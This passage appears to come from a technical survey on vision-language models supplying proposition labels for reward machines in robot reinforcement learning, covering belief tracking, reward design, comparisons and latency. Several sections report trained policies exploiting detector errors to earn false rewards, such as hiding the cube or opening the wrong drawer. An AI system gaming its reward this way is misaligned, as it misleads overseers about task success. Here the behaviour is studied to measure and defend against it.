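Li and colleagues also replaced the trained labelling model in the traffic environment with GPT-4o. They rendered each grid as an image and asked GPT-4o to name, in one word, the colour of the cell containing the red triangle that marks the agent. They ran the trusting and independent trackers on its answers for 100 recorded episodes of random driving and scored each tracker by the average log-probability it gave to the true machine state. GPT-4o did nearly as well as the network trained on true labels and far better than a network with random weights.

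This was an early sign that a general model could supply labels for a reward machine without further training, but the test was easy because it used one simple grid and a question about one colour. Nobody trained a policy on the answers, and random driving does not learn to exploit a tracker's errors as a trained agent does. In the main experiments, the networks labelled this environment well enough for the independent tracker, but the agent with the trusting tracker still learned to reverse through red lights. A high score on recorded episodes would not have ruled out this behaviour.

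### RM-VLM's belief update

Parac and Ardon build on the independent tracker but add information about the VLM and the task. Their method treats the VLM's label as evidence about an unseen true label. For each possible true label, it uses the label's prior probability, the probability that the VLM would give its answer if that label were true, and the state the machine would move to.

The tracker's first input is a pair of error rates for each proposition p. The VLM answers "yes" with probability TPR_p (the true-positive rate) when p is true, and with probability FPR_p (the false-positive rate) when p is false. Multiplying the probabilities of its answers for all propositions gives P(L̃ | L), the probability that the VLM returns label L̃ when the true label is L. Parac and Ardon estimate the rates from a small set of episodes with true labels, so the tracker needs some labelled data even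 though the VLM needs no training.

The second ingredient is a prior P(L | u), the probability of each true label when the machine is in state u. Software builds it from the language model's text-only answers about each lasting proposition. The table shows how a pair of answers becomes a probability that the proposition is true:

| | One action can change it | One action cannot change it |
|---|---|---|
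| True on arrival | 1 − ε | 1 |
| False on arrival | ε | 0 |

Here ε is a small number, 0.005 in the manipulation environment. For momentary events, the language model lists the combinations that can occur together, and all others get probability zero.

The update first computes a weight for each pair of machine states and then the new belief:

C(u, u′, L̃) = Σ_L P(L | u) · 1[δ_u(u, L) = u′] · P(L̃ | L)

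b_t(u′) = Σ_u b_{t−1}(u) · C(u, u′, L̃) / Z

Z is whatever number makes the new beliefs add up to 1.

#### A worked example

Parac and Ardon illustrate the update with the task "reach a red object" in GeoGrid, where every object has both a colour and a shape. The prior probability is 58/64 for an empty cell, 1/64 for each of the six objects, and zero for "red" without a shape. Every proposition has a true-positive rate of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.05. The VLM answers "yes" to "red" and "no" to everything else.

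| What is really in the agent's cell | Prior | Chance of this answer | Product | Next machine state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 58/64 | 0.05 × 0.95⁴ = 0.041 | 0.0369 | u₀ |
| A red circle or triangle | 2/64 | 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.95³ = 0.077 | 0.0024 | Accepted |
| A green or blue object | 4/64 | 0.05 × 0.1² × 0.95² = 0.0005 | 0.00003 | u₀ |

The products for u₀ make up 94% of the total, so the belief stays mostly on the initial state. A tracker that treats every label as correct would have marked the task complete. If the VLM answers "yes" to both "red" and "circle", the cell can be empty only if both answers are false alarms. The weights become about 0.002 for u₀ and 0.011 for the accepting state, which now has 84% of the belief.

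The calculation assumes that the VLM's errors about colour and shape are independent. If the VLM misidentifies the agent's cell, it may report both the colour and the shape of a neighbouring object, and the tracker will count a single mistake as two pieces of evidence. The prior helps against isolated errors such as a lone "red", but not against errors that form a plausible label.

#### Taking belief back

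Because the prior depends on the machine state, later labels can shift belief back to an earlier state, which the independent tracker does not allow. The example below uses a small machine with one state for a shut drawer, one for an open drawer, and a transition in each direction, and the drawer starts shut. The VLM's drawer labels have a true-positive rate of 0.90 and a false-positive rate of 0.33, as in the manipulation environment, and ε = 0.005.

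| VLM's answer | Open | Open | Open | Open | Open | Shut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that the drawer is open | 1% | 5% | 13% | 30% | 54% | 15% |

A single "open" label barely changes the belief, because a false alarm is much more likely than the drawer opening at that exact step. After five "open" labels in a row, an open drawer is the more likely explanation, but one "shut" label reverses most of the change.

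The update still assumes independent errors, so one reflection that lasts five frames would have the same effect as an open drawer. RM-VLM's interpolation between sampled frames can also turn one wrong answer into ten or more wrong labels in a row, and the formula doesn't correct for this.

#### Preconditions

The third ingredient is the machine's "unlocked" stage between "locked" and "open" for both the drawer and the window. While the machine state is "window locked", the prior gives an open window zero probability. The belief therefore cannot reach the accepting state until the VLM has reported an unlocked window, no matter how often it reports an open one.

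This prior is sensible for an event the task requires, but it can be dangerous for one the task forbids. If the robot's elbow forced a locked window open, a tracker with this prior would treat every correct report of it as an error. A designer who wants to detect such accidents should give them a small probability instead of zero.

### The trackers compared on a VLM's labels

Parac and Ardon trained policies on recorded data using each tracker, and also using RM-VLM's tracker with perfect labels. The figures are success rates in the manipulation environment, averaged over five training runs.

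| Task | Trusting | Independent | RM-VLM's tracker | RM-VLM's tracker, perfect labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer and the window | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Close both and re-engage the locks | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| Put the cube in the drawer | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Put the cube in the drawer and open the window | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The choice of tracker made almost no difference in GeoGrid and the pickup environment, where the VLM's labels are accurate enough to trust. No tracker was more than 0.05 below the result with perfect labels.

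The large gain in the table may not come from the belief update alone, because the trackers also used different machines. In the manipulation environment, Parac and Ardon ran the trusting and independent trackers on machines without the "unlocked" states, on the grounds that these states exist only to support the prior. The paper doesn't include a trusting tracker on the machine with the "unlocked" states, which would show how much of the gain comes from the preconditions alone.

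#### How the robot opens a window that the VLM cannot judge

In the first task, the policy succeeds as often as it does with perfect labels. This is surprising because the VLM's label for "the window is fully open" is barely better than a guess. A single "yes" multiplies the odds that the window is open by only 1.3.

The most likely explanation is that the robot doesn't need this label much, because it may learn to unlock things from the reward and to open them from the recordings. The lock labels are at least 97% accurate, and RM-VLM adds a reward for progress through the machine, so the robot gets a reliable signal for unlocking the window. It then only has to slide the window open, which the recordings show many times. A policy that imitates the recordings without any reward already succeeds in 60% of episodes, about as often as the policy with the tracker that treats labels as correct.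 The learning algorithm also favours actions similar to the recorded ones.

The last task in the table fits this account too. Imitation alone almost never completes it (1%), but it also rarely gets the cube into the drawer (4%), and the VLM's label for the cube is excellent.

If this is right, the 0.98 is little evidence that the tracker can detect when the window is open. The same tracker could be a poor monitor for "never open the window", where the robot's habits can't make up for the missing observation. Comparing the tracker's belief with the true machine state at each step would test this directly.

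Closing and locking lacks this advantage. The VLM can reliably see that a lock is engaged, but in this environment the robot can lock a drawer while it is open, so a red handle does not show that the drawer is shut. Parac and Ardon attribute the drop from 0.97 to 0.53 to the VLM's difficulty in detecting a closed drawer and window. That difficulty can't fully explain the drop, because another learning algorithm, Flow Q-learning, reached 0.92 on this task with the same kind of VLM-based reward. The labels contained enough information for a good policy, but the first algorithm failed to learn one from them.

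### Flipped labels and wrong error rates

The GeoGrid test with artificially flipped labels is a cleaner comparison because all three trackers use the same machine. Parac and Ardon flipped labels at the same rate during training and evaluation, and judged success by the true machine state.

| Labels flipped | Ordering task: trusting | Independent | RM-VLM's | Safety task: trusting | Independent | RM-VLM's |
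|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| 0.5% | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 2% | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| 5% | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.79 |

With the trusting tracker, the ordering results are close to what would happen if every episode with a wrong machine state failed. At 2%, for example, 46% of episodes had a wrong state and 45% failed.

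On the ordering task, the independent tracker does worse than treating the labels as correct, and it never succeeds at noise levels of 2% or above. Parac and Ardon explain that without a prior over labels, its belief spreads across too many machine states. The ordering task has many states because there are six objects to visit. On the safety task, which has only three visits, the independent tracker does better than treating the labels as correct at the higher noise levels.

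RM-VLM's tracker is the best at every noise level above zero, and here its advantage comes from the prior. But the label flips suit the tracker because they are independent, as its update assumes, and often produce impossible labels, such as a colour without a shape. A VLM that repeats the same plausible mistake for twenty frames would be a harder test.

The tracker also had the correct error rates in this test. To see how incorrect rates affect it, Parac and Ardon gave it half or twice the true rate on the ordering task.

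| Labels flipped | Half the true rate | True rate | Twice the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| 5% | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.00 |

A rough estimate of the noise rate is good enough when the true rate is 2%. At 5%, assuming half the true rate does no harm, but assuming double makes the belief so diffuse that the agent learns nothing. On this evidence, a designer with only a few labelled episodes should prefer the lower end of the plausible range. But the test scaled the rates for all propositions together. A VLM can be much worse on one proposition than on the rest, as with the window, and a single rate for all would hide that.

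## Training a policy on model-supplied labels

In RM-VLM, the policy receives the belief over machine states as part of its input and is rewarded according to changes in that belief. A wrong label can therefore mislead the robot while it acts and reinforce the wrong behaviour during training. Parac and Ardon found that policies trained this way did much better than policies trained on a VLM's judgement of the whole task. However, their experiments relied on more human and simulator input than "zero-shot" suggests. Studies of other VLM rewards have also found that training can make a detector's errors more common.

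### From labels to reward

Parac and Ardon start with recorded episodes that have no rewards. The VLM labels the images, the tracker converts the labels into a belief b_t over machine states, and changes in the belief become rewards. An offline reinforcement learning algorithm, which learns from a fixed set of recordings, then trains a policy that takes the image and the belief as input.

The reward is the change in the total that the machine is expected to have paid out so far. Let α_t(u) be the expected total up to step t, given that the machine is now in state u. Then

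R_t = Σ_u b_t(u) · α_t(u)

r_t = R_t − R_{t−1}

The program computes α_t(u′) by averaging α_{t−1}(u) + δ_r(u, u′) over every state u that the machine could have come from. The weights are b_{t−1}(u) · C(u, u′, L̃), as in the belief update. If the belief is certain at every step, r_t is the machine's ordinary reward.

For "reach a red object", the total is 1 in the accepting state and 0 in u₀, so r_t is the change in the belief that the task is complete. In the worked example from the previous section, the reward for the lone label "red" is about 0.06, whereas the trusting tracker would give 1. The reward for the more plausible pair "red" and "circle" is 0.84. If later labels lower the belief, the reward is negative. Apart from discounting, an episode's rewards add up to its final R_t, so a false alarm adds nothing overall unless it lasts until the end of the episode.

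This reward is close to zero for long stretches, for example while the arm moves towards the handle. Parac and Ardon therefore add a bonus for progress through the machine. Each machine state gets a value

v(u) = max 0.9 · (r + v(u′))

where the maximum is over the transitions out of u, and terminal states have value 0. In the drawer machine, v is 0.81 at u₀ and 0.9 at u₁. An optional term also rewards progress towards the next transition. The VLM estimates how close the robot is to meeting the transition's condition, as a number p between 0 and 1, and the combined value is

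V(s, u) = (1 − p) · v(u) + p · (r + γ · v(u′))

for whichever transition gives the highest result. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a half-open drawer at u₀ (p = 0.5) has a value of 0.85. The bonus at each step is γ times the new value minus the old one. A bonus of this form does not change which policy is optimal, so in theory a bad estimate of p can slow learning but cannot change the task. A bad label can.

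The optional term raised final success on one of the twelve tasks, lowered it on seven and left four unchanged, although it sometimes sped up early learning in GeoGrid. Parac and Ardon attribute some of the poor results to the rule for "and", which takes the lower of two separate estimates. An agent close to both a red triangle and a blue circle would get a high estimate for "on the red circle", even if the red circle were on the far side of the grid.

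### Comparison with whole-task rewards

The usual alternative is to have a model judge the whole task. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey ways to do this in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*. The score can be the similarity between the image and the instruction, the probability the model gives to "true" when asked whether the task is complete, or the model's estimate of the percentage completed. One can also ask the model which of two images shows more progress and train a reward model on its answers. They regard an untuned model's score as a rough semantic prior that often needs normalising or thresholding before it can serve as a reward.

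It is unclear whether a whole-task reward should be graded or a simple yes or no. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a VLM to score simulated robot episodes, and policies learned faster from a five-level progress score than from a success label. *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (2026) uses an untuned VLM only to verify success and reports better results for robots that learn from scratch. The choice matters less with a reward machine, which can turn several yes-no labels into intermediate rewards.

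Parac and Ardon compared RM-VLM with three methods that don't use a machine. The first imitates the recordings. The second uses the progress estimator from *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners* (Ma, Hejna and colleagues, 2024), which prompts a VLM for a completion percentage for each frame and shuffles the frames to avoid the position drift described earlier. The third prompts the VLM for the first frame in which the whole task is complete and gives a reward there. The figures are success rates averaged over five training runs.

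| Environment | Task | Imitation | Whole-task progress | Whole-task success | RM-VLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeoGrid | Three triangles in sequence | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.14 | 1.00 |
| | The same sequence, repeated* | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 1.00 |
| | Six objects, ordered by colour | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| | Three colours, avoiding triangles | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.95 |
| Manipulation | Open the drawer and the window | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
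| | Close both and re-engage the locks | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.53 |
| | Put the cube in the drawer | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.87 |
| | Put the cube in the drawer and open the window | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| Pickup | Three boxes in sequence | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.74 |
| | Six objects, ordered by colour | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.74 |
| | Three balls in sequence, never a box | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.56 |
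| | A ball, a box, then another ball | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.93 |

*Completed cycles, relative to the number with perfect labels.

RM-VLM has the best score in every row, usually by a wide margin. Labeling errors don't explain its lower scores in the pickup environment, since perfect labels barely improved them.

RM-VLM's policies also had an expert's breakdown of each task, so the margins do not isolate the benefit of asking about propositions. For "Put the cube in the drawer", the whole-task question is almost the same as the question for "the cube is in the drawer", yet the policies' success rates are 0.02 and 0.87, respectively. The prompts differ because the proposition query includes reference frames. The rewards also differ, because the success judge marks at most one frame in a recording of about 1,000 steps, whereas the machine can also reward earlier subtasks, such as opening the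 drawer. Training a policy with the machine's structure but a whole-task judge would help to separate these effects.

Parac and Ardon repeated the manipulation tasks with a second learning algorithm, Flow Q-learning. "Best alternative" is the highest score among the three methods that don't use a machine.

| Task | Implicit Q-learning: best alternative | RM-VLM | Flow Q-learning: best alternative | RM-VLM |
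|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer and the window | 0.73 | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.99 |
| Close both and re-engage the locks | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.92 |
| Put the cube in the drawer | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.04 | 0.61 |
| Put the cube in the drawer and open the window | 0.02 | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.47 |

The advantage over the alternatives holds when the algorithm changes, so it is not specific to one. But the change raised the success rate on "close and lock" by 0.39 and lowered it on both cube tasks by 0.26. Because the algorithm affects success rates this much, a policy's success rate is a poor measure of the quality of the labels it learned from.

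### Why the machine's memory helps

A small test in GeoGrid gives a cleaner explanation. The task was to reach a triangle and then a circle, and Parac and Ardon asked the VLM to estimate progress in 200 optimal episodes. They scored the estimates by rank correlation with the true frame order, with 1 as a perfect score.

| What the VLM judged | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| The whole task | 0.54 |
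| The whole task, with visited objects coloured yellow | 0.88 |
| Each half separately, split where the VLM's labels put the first goal | 0.99 |

An ordinary image doesn't show whether the agent has already been to the triangle. Shuffling the frames stops the VLM from using their order as a shortcut, but it also removes the history. The yellow marks put the history back into the image. Splitting the episode makes the history unnecessary, because each half has only one goal.

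Part of the gain from splitting may be automatic. If every frame in the second half ranks above every frame in the first, a correct split into equal halves gives an average correlation of 0.75 even when the order within each half is random, though 0.99 is far above that. Splitting the question made no clear difference in the earlier test with "reach a red object or a triangle", which needed no memory. Together, the two tests suggest that propositions help mainly because the machine keeps a record of what has happened, and less because short questions are easier to answer.

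### How much supervision remains

Parac and Ardon never fine-tuned the VLM, but people and the simulator supplied a good deal of other information.

| Input | Source | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Propositions, machines and priors | Experts | All policy training |
| Scene descriptions and question wording | People | VLM prompts |
| One true and one false frame per proposition | Labelled examples | Labelling in GeoGrid and the manipulation environment |
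| Episodes with true labels | Simulator | The tracker's error rates |
| Recordings steered towards the goals | Simulator | Training data for GeoGrid and the pickup environment |
| True success of partly trained policies | Simulator | Choice of the final policy |

A language model can write nearly all of this correctly, so the first row matters less than it might seem. However, nobody has yet trained policies on the generated versions.

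In each GeoGrid episode, the data-collection program followed one of the four task machines. At 70% of steps it moved along the shortest path to the nearest object that would advance the machine, and otherwise it acted randomly. The pickup program did the same at 90% of steps. These recordings therefore contain many near-solutions that depended on perfect labels. The manipulation recordings are a fairer test in this respect because they come from an existing dataset of undirected play, although Parac and Ardon re-rendered them from the simulator's stored states with a transparent arm.

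Choosing the final policy by true success is the hardest step to reproduce outside a simulator. On the manipulation tasks, Parac and Ardon evaluated each run every 20,000 training steps with 50 episodes, or 2,500 judged episodes per run, compared with 1,000 in the training set. They used separate episodes for the reported scores and chose the other methods' policies in the same way, so the comparison is fair. But if a policy got better at earning false rewards late in training, this procedure would hide the change by selecting an earlier version with higher true success.

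"Zero-shot" thus reasonably describes the VLM but not the whole pipeline. A stricter test would use the generated machines, guess the error rates and keep the last policy from each run. The experiments with wrong error rates suggest that guessing would be acceptable, at least if the guesses are on the low side.

### Why training favours false rewards

A detector can be less accurate after a policy has trained on its labels than it was on recordings. An opaque arm can hide the cube, so RM-VLM's rule that an invisible cube must be in the drawer might produce a false positive in 1% of recorded frames. A robot that learns by acting can discover that covering the cube at u₁ earns the full reward. Nearly all its completions are then false, even though the detector has not changed. The agent that reversed through red lights had found a similar gap in its tracker.

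Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, use a standard formula to predict which errors will grow. Many training methods maximise reward but penalise departures from the initial policy π₀. For an episode τ, the ideal result is

π(τ) ∝ π₀(τ) · e^{r(τ)/β}

where β is the strength of the penalty. How much more likely an episode becomes depends only on its reward, whether or not the robot deserved it. If a completed task pays 1 and anything else pays 0, all the rewarded episodes grow by the same factor, and the ratio of false to real completions stays where it started.

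Suppose a detector recognises every real success and also accepts 2% of failures.

| Success rate before training | Rewarded episodes that are real | Rewarded episodes that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 15% |
| 1% | 34% | 66% |

With strong training, almost every episode earns the reward, so the last column becomes the policy's failure rate. In the first row, false completions rise from 1.8% of all episodes to 15% while real success rises from 10% to 85%. The success rate alone would not reveal the increase in false completions. The final result depends on the precision of the "complete" signal on the initial policy's own episodes, and a weak initial policy makes that precision low even with a good detector. Real training can also produce behaviour that the initial policy never showed, which the formula does not cover.

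### Measured cases

Luo and colleagues measured this pattern with Robometer, a model trained to score robot videos. Robometer takes eight frames and returns the probability that the whole task succeeded. The robot had to open the middle of several drawers, and the failure of interest was opening the upper one instead.

| Reward used in training | Change in success | Change in wrong-drawer failures |
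|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 points | +10.9 points |
| True completion | +13.9 points | +1.6 points |

The initial policy succeeded in 17.2% of episodes and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. On a physical robot, the wrong-drawer rate was 8.3% before training, 24.2% after training on Robometer and 10.0% after training on true completion.

Beforehand, Robometer scored a random success higher than a random failure 85% of the time, but only 54% of the time, close to chance, when the failure involved the wrong drawer. The overall figure was higher because most failures were episodes in which little happened, and these were easy to recognise.

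These are whole-task scores, but labels for a proposition such as "the middle drawer is open" could be wrong in the same way. When Luo and colleagues changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores to episodes that opened the middle one, so it did not match the instruction to the right drawer. Turning the instruction into a proposition would not fix this error but would make it easier to find, because a designer could measure the false-positive rate on frames where only another drawer is open.

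In *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained agents to follow a list of instructions, with rewards from a fine-tuned similarity model that scored the agents' behavior against the current instruction. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, agents received rewards for falling off cliffs. Across three environments, agents with these rewards did worse than agents with no extra reward. To compare the effects of missing and false rewards, they removed some correct rewards or added small false ones at some locations. The false rewards did more harm.

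A reward machine prevents some of the errors they describe. The similarity scores stayed high when the agent did only the first part of an instruction or did the parts in the wrong order, whereas a reward machine checks that all the parts are done in order. It also gives a reward only once per transition, so an agent cannot keep collecting the same reward by standing still. Tasks that can be undone need more care. RM-VLM's machines give a reward of −1 for leaving the accepting state, since otherwise a robot could keep collecting reward by opening and closing a drawer. But a reward machine does not prevent "red" from being confused with "blue".

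Untuned VLMs have failed as whole-task judges too. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a policy trained only on a VLM's yes-no answers earned increasing predicted reward but never completed the task. Lee and colleagues trained a real robot arm with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a VLM built for robotics, and with their own fine-tuned scorer. The table shows success over 20 trials.

| Source of reward | Put a toy monkey on a towel | Open a drawer |
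|---|---|---|
| None (initial policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B (fine-tuned) | 50% | 80% |
| Human | 75% | 90% |

Gemini gave one episode five out of five even though the drawer stayed shut. When asked to describe the video, it wrote that the gripper had closed around the handle and pulled. Current models may make fewer such mistakes.

Accuracy on recordings is still worth measuring because it correlated at 0.83 with the success of the trained policies in Lee and colleagues' simulations. The models in those simulations ranged from poor to good, and the correlation concerns only success. Luo and colleagues' result shows that one particular failure can become more common even as success rises, which a correlation with success can miss.

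#### A yes-no question about one image

The closest measured case to a proposition label comes from *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). A simulated arm had to place a cube in a tray, and an untuned VLM answered one yes-no question about the final image. A common failure was a "hover", in which the gripper still held the cube above the tray floor. In the main experiment, training kept only the episodes that the simulator confirmed as successes, so the VLM's answers did not affect it.

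| Measure | Without training | With training |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 66.8% | 97.0% |
| Episodes that end in a hover | 15.9% | 1.8% |
| Hovers that the VLM accepts | 31.1% | 50.0% |
| All episodes that are accepted hovers | 5.0% | 0.9% |

Undetected failures became rarer, but the VLM missed a larger share of the hovers that remained. More of these were below the tray's rim, where the low camera could not see the gap under the cube. In a separate test, the VLM accepted 148 of 160 hovers below the rim and none of 160 above it. So a false-positive rate can change during training even if nothing rewards the policy for fooling the detector.

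The effect may depend on the controller's simplicity. It had only a few parameters, and released and unreleased cubes shared the same height setting, so learning to release lower also made it hover lower. Refitting the controller to all episodes, with no selection, already raised the acceptance rate to 41.4%.

Guan and colleagues also let the VLM choose the training episodes, in eight combinations of model, task and camera. As a control, they shuffled its verdicts separately within the successful and the failed episodes, which kept the number of errors in each batch but made them random. The real verdicts gave clearly worse results in four of the eight combinations. In the worst case, the policy trained on the real verdicts succeeded 75.8% of the time, compared with 92.8% for the shuffled ones, because the VLM kept accepting episodes in which the cube lay on the table behind the tray. This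 is direct evidence that systematic errors can harm training more than random errors at the same rate.

### Offline and online training

Offline training limits this kind of exploitation. RM-VLM's policies learned from recordings that the VLM had already labelled, so they could not search for new images that it would mislabel. They could still learn from false rewards in the recordings, such as those from the many times the VLM wrongly labelled a drawer as open. But the learning algorithms favour recorded actions, so the policies are unlikely to learn an elaborate way of triggering false rewards unless the recordings contain it.

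Online training has no such limit. Luo, Huang, Lee and their colleagues all trained on new episodes from the changing policy, and Guan and colleagues collected a new batch in each round. Parac and Ardon's online run in GeoGrid succeeded, but it was unlikely to reveal a problem. GeoGrid has ten layouts and 64 cells, so the agent can see at most 640 different images, and the labelled recordings contain 46,890 steps, which leaves nothing unfamiliar for it to find. A run in the manipulation environment with an opaque arm would be a much harder test, especially if it reported both how often the tracker registered the task as complete and how often it was complete.

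### Defences and their results

The simplest defence is to be stricter about what counts as true. *VLAW* (2026) accepts an episode only if a fine-tuned VLM gives "yes" a probability above 0.8, which reduced false positives in a check against 40 hand-labelled episodes. Huang and colleagues combined a strict threshold with a one-off reward and a penalty that grows with how often the same instruction has recently counted as fulfilled, so that a signal that fires constantly adds little reward. For one of their two reward models, this tripled the score in a grid world (12.4 to 37.5), helped slightly in Montezuma's Revenge (0.142 to 0.162) and hurt in a survival game (9.4 to 8.0).

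Before training, Luo and colleagues propose running the initial policy, labeling its episodes by hand or from the simulator, and comparing the average reward of each kind of failure with the average over the episodes it could replace. In the drawer task, wrong-drawer failures averaged 0.61 and all episodes 0.32, so the check predicted that these higher-scoring failures would spread. Its predictions were right in all nine of their studies, and seven of them were made in advance. In a block-stacking task, the share of stacks with the wrong cube rose from 20% to 69% in one arrangement and fell to zero in two others, all as predicted. The check took 120 to 512 episodes, compared with 5,040 for a training run. With a reward machine, one could run it for each rewarded transition.

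One repair, which works only in simulation, puts every object that the instruction does not name back in its starting place after each episode, then renders the images again and scores those. Opening the wrong drawer then earns no reward. This stopped wrong-drawer failures from increasing, and it raised success from 19% to 82% in the stacking arrangement that had gone wrong. A simpler rule, which cancelled the reward if any other object moved, failed on the drawer task because successful episodes also nudge the other drawers.

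Guan and colleagues compared final success rates across the eight combinations of three safeguards for a VLM that selects training episodes. Selecting episodes by the simulator's true labels instead gave a final success rate of 97.0%.

| Safeguard | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 75.6% |
| Reject if the VLM also reports that the gripper holds the cube | 91.6% | 71.0% |
| Stricter threshold | 92.8% | 72.8% |
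| Require a "yes" from another camera as well | 95.9% | 93.8% |

The camera was the only safeguard without a bad worst case, but it needs extra hardware and another query. The stricter threshold rejected about two thirds of the real successes where it had to be set at 0.995.

The gripper question is easy to express in a logical specification, since "the cube is in the tray and the gripper is not holding it" is c ∧ ¬h. Adding it helped a lot in some combinations but lowered success from 91.4% to 71.0% in another. A designer who adds such a condition also has to measure how often the model wrongly reports that the gripper is holding the cube, because each such error rejects a real success.

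## Latency, cost and ways to query less

A labelling function has to give a truth value for every proposition at every time step, so T steps with n propositions need T × n labels, not counting repeated queries. A robot that tracks five propositions at ten steps per second needs 50 labels a second, or 180,000 an hour. A large VLM is usually too slow to supply these while the robot is moving, and too expensive to supply them for a long training run. Designers therefore try to get most labels without a new VLM query.

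### The cost of labelling every step

For the grid world GeoGrid, Parac and Ardon labelled 46,890 steps with five propositions each, or 234,450 labels. This took about 30 GPU-hours, which is 0.46 seconds per label. Their online training runs in the same environment last 10 million steps. At the same rate, labelling one run would take

10,000,000 × 5 × 0.46 s ≈ 6,400 GPU-hours

That is almost nine months on a single GPU, whereas a training run takes about three hours. Five runs for each of four tasks would take about 128,000 GPU-hours.

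GeoGrid has at most 640 different images, so a program could label them all in about 25 minutes, store the 3,200 answers and look them up from then on. This would not work on a robot, because a real camera almost never produces the same image twice.

The table shows what the labels cost in each environment, with the cost of training one policy offline for comparison.

| Environment | Steps recorded | Questions to the VLM | Labelling (GPU-hours) | One offline training run (GPU-hours) |
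|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeoGrid | 46,890 | Five for every frame | 30 | 2.5 |
| Manipulation | 1,000,000 | Five for every tenth frame | 70 | 3–4 |
| Pickup | 728,355 | Six for every episode | 125 | 8.5 |

In the manipulation environment, each answer took about half a second, so labelling every frame would have taken around 700 GPU-hours. In the pickup environment, each question covered a whole episode of about 146 frames and took 15 seconds, or 0.1 seconds per frame. This was probably faster because the VLM gives only one frame number per episode, whereas in the other environments it writes an analysis and a value for every frame, and models generate text one token at a time. The optional progress estimates took another 220 GPU-hours, nearly as much as all the labels, and lowered final success more often than they raised it.

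Grouping questions reduces the number of queries. RM-VLM puts all the frames of an episode into one query, and Athalye and colleagues' Pix2Pred puts all the propositions into one. The model then processes the shared images and instructions only once, but it still has to write a label for each question.

### Response times and control rates

The 0.46 seconds is an average over a large batch. A GPU processes many requests at once, so a single answer can take much longer to arrive. Published timings of a VLM that answers proposition questions at every step are hard to find, and the closest figures come from systems that monitor robots for failures. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) uses a VLM to set up its monitoring and smaller networks for the rest. *Foresight* (2026) predicts failures with a world model, a network that forecasts how a scene will develop. *VLA-Corrector* (2026) uses a small monitor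 without a VLM.

| System | Component | Time per call | How often it runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Robot-WATCHDOG* | VLM | 7.03 s | Once per task |
| *Robot-WATCHDOG* | Object tracker and small failure detector | 0.030 s | Every frame |
| *Foresight* | World model and small failure detector | 0.183 s | Every 16 control steps |
| *VLA-Corrector* | Small monitor | 0.027 s | While the robot executes an action |

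The systems ran on different hardware, so the times are only roughly comparable. *Robotic Manipulation is Vision-to-Geometry Mapping* (2026) lists eight learned robot controllers that run at about 3 to 10 Hz, which leaves 0.1 to 0.33 seconds per action. At 10 Hz, a seven-second call would last for 70 actions. That call ran on an RTX 3090, an older consumer GPU. A yes-no answer from a small model on newer hardware should be much faster, but it would have to be 70 times faster to fit into one action at that rate.

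A robot can wait for each answer, at the price of moving more slowly. *vla.cpp* (2026) gives a formula for a robot that executes S actions, Δt seconds apart, and then waits L seconds for a model:

actions per second ≈ S / (L + S · Δt)

In its test, a robot arm executed 25 actions at 20 Hz before each wait. As the waiting time rose from 0.11 to 3.65 seconds, the arm's effective rate fell from 17.7 to 5.0 actions per second. The arm was waiting for a model to choose its next actions, but waiting for a labelling function would have the same effect. A 10 Hz robot that waited one second for labels before every action would execute 0.9 actions per second.

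The robot can also keep moving while the model works. The monitor in *VLA-Corrector* runs in parallel with the controller on an arm that takes 0.1 seconds per action, and delays the controller by only 0.008 milliseconds on average. A slow VLM could also run without holding up the controller, but its labels would describe a scene that has since changed.

### Late labels and safety conditions

Suppose a VLM takes two seconds to label an image and starts on a new image as soon as it finishes the last one. If the window opens just after the camera has taken an image, the next image comes two seconds later and its label two seconds after that. A robot that takes ten actions per second will have taken 40 more actions by then. The reward machine still reaches the correct verdict if the window stays open long enough to appear in an image, but too late to stop the robot.

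Even an instant label would come too late to prevent the violation, because "the window is open" becomes true only once the robot has broken the rule. To prevent it, a designer needs an earlier warning, such as "the arm is close to the window", with a distance that depends on the delay. An arm moving at 10 centimetres per second covers 40 centimetres during a four-second delay, so the warning has to start at that distance plus the arm's stopping distance. On a small table, this would put much of the workspace off limits.

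For a goal, a late label usually only wastes time. If the label for the open drawer is late, the machine stays at u₀ for a few more seconds. Labels that arrive out of order can do more harm, for example if the VLM answers a question about a later pickup before one about an earlier pickup. The program should therefore store the time of each image and pass the labels to the machine in the order the images were taken. Recorded data avoids both problems, because all the labels are available before anyone computes a reward.

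### Labelling a dataset once

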